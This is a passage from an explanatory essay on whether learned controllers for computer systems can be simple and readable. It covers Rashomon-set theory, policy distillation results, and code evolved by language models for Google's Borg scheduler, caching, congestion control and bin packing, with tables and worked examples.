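Semenova and colleagues concede that a random draw is artificial and also give a more realistic argument. Suppose every complex model has a simple model close to it, and models close to each other have similar losses. If the Rashomon set is large enough to include a good complex model and everything close to it, it must also include a simple one.

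The researchers' theorems about real-world performance concern the set of models that would be good on all future data, which nobody can measure. They suggest estimating its size indirectly by running several different standard algorithms. If all perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that this happens mainly when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different results. Noise makes it hard to tell good models apart, and complicated models that fit accidents in the data perform worse. Complex networks do better on tasks without this noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Choosing a bitrate is probably noisy, since two connections with identical readings can behave quite differently during the next download. But Rudin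 also considers purely linear models too simple for most problems and prefers small, carefully optimised decision trees, or sums of one curve for each input. ABRL's formula is therefore simpler than her theory suggests.

### From predictions to control

Rudin's examples are nearly all single predictions. A controller's choices also affect which states come next, so it is harder to get the independent examples that these theorems assume. The random-draw argument can still hold if each example is a whole recorded session and the loss is the controller's total result on that session. This is a bigger problem for the closeness argument, because two policies that differ only slightly at each step can end up in very different states.

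Policies that perform equally well in training can also perform very differently outside it. The copies of Aurora that did well in training amount to a small Rashomon set, yet more than half of them failed in new conditions. A simple policy chosen from such a set could fail too.

ABRL supports Rudin's claim that a simple model often exists, at least for a task with two main inputs, but it also shows that finding one can be difficult. When Mao and colleagues trained a linear policy directly by reinforcement learning, it did no better than Facebook's old rule. They suspect that reinforcement learning has trouble reaching the best linear policy, and that a network with many more weights than it needs is easier to train. Rudin herself warns that interpretable models may be hard to find, and says that black boxes can be useful in the search for them.

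The formula may not have required a neural network. Mao and colleagues say that for a simple policy of a fixed form, methods such as Bayesian optimisation are currently more practical than reinforcement learning. The engineers could have searched directly for the best a, b and c in the simulator, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

### Simple and neural policies on the same task

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions always has an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree with a linear formula at each branching point. Choosing a simple policy for these mazes therefore need not reduce performance. The tree's depth grows in proportion to log k + 2ᵈ, so in two dimensions, doubling the number of obstacles adds only a fixed number of levels. In ten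 dimensions, 2ᵈ is 1,024, and few people would find a tree that deep readable.

Experiments on more complicated problems give mixed results. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained neural networks to play two Atari games and to land a simulated spacecraft, then fitted three kinds of simple model to the networks' decisions. The table shows each simple model's score as a percentage of its network's score. PPO, A2C and DQN are standard methods for training the networks.

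| Task and training method | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

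(On the Atari games, the A2C networks always took the same action, so copying them was trivial.)

The negative scores mean that the spacecraft crashed. Qian and colleagues attribute this to small errors at each step that added up over the flight. Linear regression also suited this task poorly because it predicts an action's number and rounds it, but the numbers are only labels. In LunarLander, the left engine is action 1, the main engine is 2 and the right engine is 3, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine. Bitrates have a natural order, so ABRL's formula doesn't have this problem. Logistic regression calculates a separate linear score for each action and picks the most probable one, and it nearly matched the PPO network.

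The DQN row for LunarLander shows that fidelity can be a poor guide to performance. The tree agreed with the network on 78% of states but earned less than half its score, while logistic regression agreed on 73% and earned almost twice the network's score. The network must have learned a weak policy for an imperfect copy to score so much higher.

The good Atari results are weaker evidence of readability than they seem. The simple models used 16 features that a neural network had extracted from the screen, and nobody knows what each feature means. So an engineer can follow the tree's comparisons without understanding the game situation they describe.

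*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, of about 40,000 linear policies, decision trees and very small neural networks fitted to the decisions of larger networks. The small policies almost always matched the originals on classic control exercises, such as balancing a pole, but on average they did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. A decision tree gave the best balance of simplicity and performance in Pong, and a small neural network did in LunarLander. None of the small policies reached the target score in Seaquest, a game with 180 input measurements.

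Rudin could fairly object to the results for trees, because Kohler and colleagues built them with CART, which never optimises the whole tree. A bad CART tree therefore doesn't prove that no good tree exists. The small neural networks also failed at Seaquest, which suggests that the problem may have been the policies' size rather than their readability. In the control exercises and robot tasks, copies did better when they trained on states they had reached themselves, as in VIPER. Qian and colleagues trained theirs only on states that the original network had reached, which may explain part of their losses.

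Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, report a better result for linear models. They say their method, which learns from records of past decisions, matched or beat the alternatives in simulations and on data from the Chinese companies Kuaishou and Taobao. But they also call the trade-off between interpretability and performance intrinsic, because ordinary linear methods often do poorly when the effects of the inputs depend on one another.

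The number of inputs seems to matter a great deal for readability. It was by far the most useful predictor of how long Kohler and colleagues' best small policies took to reach a decision, one of their two proxies for readability. ABRL has few inputs, a throughput forecast and a buffer level, while Pensieve receives 25 numbers and Sage 69. Mao and colleagues expect that adding inputs such as the viewer's region or the type of video would probably require a neural network in the player. Pensieve's decision tree is some evidence against this, since it nearly matched the network's reward despite having more inputs than ABRL. But that tree had 200 leaves, so an engineer could trace any one decision quickly, though they would have to work through every branch to check what the signs of two coefficients show in ABRL's formula.

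## Google's cluster scheduler: readable code written by a language model

Google had a language model write a formula for part of Borg, the cluster scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. Facebook's engineers trained a neural network and then replaced it with a formula, but Google skipped the network. Google's formula still counts as a learned controller because an automatic search chose it by trial and error on recorded workloads.

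Each job needs processor time and memory. A machine has stranded resources when it has run out of one and can't use what is left of the other. Suppose a machine with 8 free cores and 32 GB of free memory takes a job that needs 4 cores and 30 GB. That leaves 4 cores with only 2 GB between them. Almost no job can run in so little memory, so the cores sit idle until the first job ends.

A machine with 6 free cores and 45 GB would have been a better choice. It would have had 2 cores and 15 GB left, which another memory-heavy job could use. Borg has to make these choices as jobs arrive, without knowing which jobs will come next. Computer scientists call this online bin packing, where the aim is to fit items into as few bins as possible. Here each item is a job with two sizes, its cores and its memory.

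### Evolving a scoring function

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the system that found Borg's new rule. AlphaEvolve comes from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and uses language models to improve programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

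1. Pick a parent program from a database, along with a few others as examples.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores.
3. Have a language model propose a change to the parent's code.
4. Run the changed program and score it.
5. Add the new program and its score to the database.

This is an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model replaces the hand-written mutations of older versions. The database keeps a variety of good programs so that the search doesn't spend all its time refining one idea. Most bad suggestions do little harm because they score badly when they run.

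An early version of AlphaEvolve started its search from the scoring function Borg already used in production. A simulator evaluated each candidate function on past snapshots of the workloads and capacity in Google's data centres. The team then tested the best candidate on recent data that the search had not used, and installed it across the whole fleet.

Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, and the new function only ranks those machines. A bad ranking can waste capacity, but it can't put a job on a machine without enough memory.

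### Reading the function

The function is short enough to check by hand. Let c be the job's CPU requirement divided by the machine's free CPU, and m the same ratio for memory. Then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though it also takes other objectives into account.

The first two terms are smaller on emptier machines. The last two measure balance. They add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of the free CPU and memory, and to more when the shares differ. Equal shares leave the machine with the same mix of free CPU and memory as before. The table gives the scores of four machines for the job that needs 4 cores and 30 GB.

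| Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.94 | −3.85 | 4 cores, 2 GB |
| 6 cores, 45 GB | 0.67 | 0.67 | −3.33 | 2 cores, 15 GB |
| 16 cores, 120 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 | 12 cores, 90 GB |
| 4 cores, 30 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 | nothing |

The second machine scores higher than the first, as it should. But the exact fit in the last row gets the lowest score, below the placement that strands four cores, even though it strands nothing.

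The function also spreads jobs out. Suppose there are two empty machines, each with 8 cores and 32 GB, and two jobs that each need 2 cores and 8 GB. After the first job is placed, its machine scores −2.67 for the second job and the empty machine scores −2.50, so the second job goes to the empty machine. A job that needs a whole machine then fits on neither, although putting both small jobs on one machine would have left the other free.

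Novikov and colleagues don't explain why such a rule saves capacity. One possible reason is that most jobs are small compared with a machine, so c and m are close to zero and the balance terms determine nearly all of the score. Borg's other objectives may also handle exact fits and very large jobs.

The published code calls the variables c and m "residuals", which normally means what is left over, but the division gives the share that the job takes. An engineer who relied on the names would conclude that the function packs machines as tightly as possible, when the printed arithmetic does the opposite.

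These odd cases don't show that the function is bad, since Google tested it on far more realistic workloads. Because the code is readable, a few lines of arithmetic were enough to find the cases, but reading it did not show whether they matter.

### The 0.7% and the choice of code

Novikov and colleagues report that the function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be the capacity of 7,000. The function had been in production for over a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

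Both claims come from Google, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Novikov and colleagues say that measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator, but they don't describe how they made the measurements, how they combined CPU and memory into one percentage, or how much the figure varied. Google also has a commercial interest in the 0.7% figure, since Google Cloud repeats it when offering AlphaEvolve to customers. Still, a simulator result that holds after deployment is better evidence than most learned controllers have, given how badly Pensieve's simulated results carried over to Puffer.

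Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural policy. Novikov and colleagues say the company chose the code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They call these qualities essential for a mission-critical system. Google, which has a great deal to lose from a bad scheduler, is making an argument close to Rudin's for replacing black boxes with interpretable models.

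However, they give no results for the neural policy, so readers can't tell how large the difference in performance was. The choice was also easy if the readable option was better on every count. A harder test would be whether Google would accept a slightly worse scheduler because it was readable.

### Caching and congestion control

Dwivedula and colleagues applied a similar method to cache eviction. Their system, PolicySmith, prompts a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to write a function that gives each cached item a priority, and the cache evicts the item with the lowest priority. The function can use the item's size, age and number of requests, statistics about the whole cache, and a list of recent evictions. Each search started from two simple rules, one that evicts the least recently used item (LRU) and one that evicts the least often requested item. The search ran for 20 rounds of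 25 candidates, and the best two candidates so far served as examples for the next round.

The team ran eight searches, each on a single recorded workload, and compared the results with 14 existing algorithms. Every evolved function matched or beat all 14 on the workload used in its search, but results varied widely on other workloads from the same collection. In a collection of 105 workloads, the best evolved function beat all 14 algorithms on 48% of the workloads, while another from the same collection did so on only 14%. On average across each collection, GDSF, a hand-written rule from 1998, performed best and an evolved function came second.

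Dwivedula and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they want a separate rule for each workload rather than one that works everywhere. If an operator could always pick the best of the 14 algorithms for each workload, adding the evolved functions to the choice would gain only about 2% more, measured as improvement over a simple first-in, first-out cache. But all eight searches together cost only about $7 in language-model fees.

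The published function is about 20 lines long and contains many unexplained numbers. Each past request adds 20 points to an item's priority, enough to offset 10,000 bytes of size or 6,000 units of time since the last request. An item that isn't among the recent evictions loses 40 points, and one requested fewer than three times loses 15. An engineer can follow every line without learning why the penalties are 40 and 15 rather than 30 and 20.

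One line may be a mistake. Dwivedula and colleagues describe it as a penalty for old items, but it seems to compare a timestamp (when an item was last requested) with a duration (a typical age). The name "ages" may be misleading, or the line may have little effect and have been kept because the function scored well anyway. A reviewer would notice the line and ask about it, whereas a wrong weight in a neural network would be harder to notice.

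The same team also had the language model write congestion control programs for the Linux kernel. Before the kernel runs an eBPF program, it checks that the program is safe. Of 100 programs the model wrote, 63 passed at the first attempt and another 19 passed after the model received the error messages. Many of the rejected programs used decimal arithmetic, which the kernel forbids, or could have divided by zero.

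On a 12 Mbps test link, the programs that passed the kernel's check used between 23% and 98% of the capacity, with average queueing delays of 2 to 40 milliseconds. The check therefore protects the machine from a crash but gives almost no indication of how well the controller performs. Dwivedula and colleagues were testing feasibility and did not compare the programs with CUBIC or BBR.

*CCA Reimagined* (2026) instead has a language model control the congestion window directly in a simulator. A second model, GPT-5, then turns the log of those decisions into rules. One rule raises the window only if no packets have needed resending, the round-trip time is stable and throughput isn't falling. The rules are easy to read, but they are inferred from the controller's decisions, so they can be wrong about it in the same ways as a decision tree fitted to a neural network.

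### Renting cheap machines

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve to evolve code for 11 systems problems. In one, a job running on rented cloud machines has to finish by a deadline. Spot machines cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones, but the provider can take them back at any moment, and each move to a new machine takes time.

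The best published policy, Uniform Progress, keeps the job on a steady schedule. A job that needs 10 hours of computing within 20 hours should have completed 5 of them by hour 10. If the job is behind, the policy takes whatever machine is available, including a spot machine that may disappear within minutes. The job can then spend much of its time moving between machines.

The evolved policy tracks how reliable spot machines have been recently, and waits when they look unreliable and there is time to spare. It saved 7% more money than Uniform Progress on average, and up to 16.7% more on individual workloads. It met every deadline in the simulator. The search took five hours and cost less than $20.

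The 7% gain may be slightly overstated, because the final test covered all the recorded workloads, including the 30% used in the search. If the gain was 10% on the workloads used in the search, for example, it would have been only 5.7% on the rest.

In other tests, the evolved code only matched the published method for moving data between clouds, and it did worse than the existing method at compressing a language model's weights. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for some of its successes. For example, it reports a speed-up for one load balancer as fivefold in the text and twofold in the summary table.

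Cheng and colleagues say they could easily understand the code in all their case studies, but they knew the problems well and had set up the searches themselves. Uniform Progress fits in about 25 lines. The printed version of its successor is nearly twice as long and calls more than a dozen functions that the listing leaves out. One of those functions calculates the safety margin that protects the deadline, so an operator can't tell from the listing why the policy never missed a deadline.

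### Programs without a language model

A readable policy doesn't require a language model. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) describes programmatic reinforcement learning, in which the policy learned by trial and error is a program instead of a neural network. Its system, ProRL, schedules factory jobs that must each pass through several machines in a fixed order, and aims to finish the last job as early as possible.

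ProRL's programs choose among five traditional rules, such as "take the job with the most work remaining". Each choice depends on a weighted sum of five measurements between 0 and 1, including the share of free machines and how much the remaining operations differ in length. A local search changes the program's structure at random, and Bayesian optimisation sets the weights.

The table shows how much longer the schedules were than the best known ones, for three sizes of a standard benchmark. The second column is for whichever of five rules, used alone, did best on each problem. The third is for a neural policy that chooses among those rules, and the fourth is for the best of four other neural methods, which build or improve schedules directly. The last is for CP-SAT, a conventional solver given an hour per problem.

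| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Neural choice of rules | Best other neural method | ProRL | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

ProRL clearly beat the neural policy that made the same kind of choice, and it beat or came close to the best of the others. But Hu and colleagues trained a new program for each problem, and a full training run took about 22 minutes. The results show that a readable program can solve a known problem well, but they don't show that it could handle jobs it wasn't trained on.

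One of ProRL's programs has only two conditions and three rules. If all five measurements are 0.5, the weighted sum in the first condition is 0.235, which is above zero, so the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If the variation in operation length rises to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the sum falls to −0.133, and the second condition selects the job with the fewest operations remaining. An engineer can calculate that the switch happens at about 0.63, but can't tell from the weights whether a factory should switch there, and to nearly the opposite rule.

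Hu and colleagues used ChatGPT to explain this program in writing, which suggests that the code isn't quite clear on its own. They acknowledge that they have yet to run studies with human users.

### Short code that is hard to explain

The best test of whether evolved code is understandable comes from bin packing, the problem behind Borg's scheduler. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, evolved several short packing rules, and its creators wrote that its programs "tend to be interpretable". Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, analyzed the rules to test this claim.

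One rule was for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units. It uses ten thresholds to give each bin a priority based on the space left after adding the item. The priority is 4 if at most 2 units are left, 3 if at most 3 are left, and so on down to 0.9, then rises gradually to 0.99.

Suppose an item of 60 units arrives and two open bins have 75 and 90 units of space. The usual rule, best fit, picks the fuller bin and leaves 15 units free. FunSearch's rule gives that bin a priority of 0.97 and the other 0.99, so it picks the emptier one and leaves 30. This makes sense because every item is at least 20 units, so a gap of 15 can never be filled.

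Herrmann and Pallez reduced the ten thresholds to two. Their rule puts an item in the fullest bin that would then have at most 7 units left. If there is no such bin, it avoids bins that would have at most 21 units left and takes the first of the rest. In this form, it is obvious that the rule either fills a bin almost completely or leaves room for another item. The original code was only about 25 lines long, but its needless distinctions made this idea hard to see.

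A second rule, for a different mix of item sizes, is only four lines long but much harder to follow. Its last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list, although the order of the list has no obvious bearing on how well an item fits. Herrmann and Pallez had to plot the rule's behaviour to find that it mostly does something simple. The rule looks for a perfect fit, then for the emptiest open bin that would still have more than 21 units free, and otherwise opens a new bin.

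They conclude that such rules are interpretable, but "not that easily", and that explaining them still takes a human expert. They also found that one line of Python could express each idea, though the search had not found these simpler versions in about 10,000 calls to a language model. *AlphaEvolve* describes a possible remedy, in which a language model grades each candidate's simplicity and the grade counts towards the candidate's score.

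Understanding the rule also showed where it would fail. The thresholds of 7 and 21 depend on the smallest item being 20 units. If items of 10 units start to arrive, a gap of 15 becomes useful, but the original rule still avoids it. The code contains no warning about this. Because Herrmann and Pallez understood the idea, they could write the thresholds as a third of the smallest item size and that size plus one, and adjust them for a new workload.

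Evolved code can overfit the workloads used to evaluate it, just as a neural network can overfit its training data, and its assumptions about those workloads can be hidden in constants. Testing on unseen workloads, as Google did, catches the worst cases only if the new workloads violate those assumptions.

Readable code doesn't come with a worst-case bound either. Hu and colleagues prove that the best possible program gets closer to the ideal policy as it gets deeper. But the theorem assumes that small changes in the measurements cause only small changes in the achievable result, and it doesn't apply to the program the search finds. An operator who wants a bound on an evolved eviction rule could get one by combining it with LRU, as with a neural predictor.

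### Review, testing and repair

Readable code helps operators even when nobody fully understands it. Engineers can review a proposed change line by line, test edge cases such as an exact fit, and step through a bad decision in a debugger. For example, Borg's formula would divide by zero if a job could request no CPU. A reviewer can quickly spot that and add a check.

Operators can also edit the code and predict what the edit will do. If exact fits turned out to matter, one extra line could give them the top score without changing any other decision. Retraining a neural network such as Sage doesn't allow such a targeted change. Readable code has less of an advantage when operators want to return to an earlier version, because they can restore a neural network's old weights just as easily. In either case, a rollback only helps after someone has noticed the problem.

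These benefits depend on people having time to read the code. FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines. Cheng and colleagues expect evolved programs to spread across several components of a system. They list keeping such programs interpretable as a problem for future research.

The number of programs could be a bigger obstacle to review than their length. Dwivedula and colleagues want systems to generate a new rule whenever the workload changes. If an operator did this weekly for 100 caches, engineers would have 5,200 new functions a year to review. Each search costs less than a dollar, far less than paying an engineer to read the result, so an operator might well start installing code that nobody had read.
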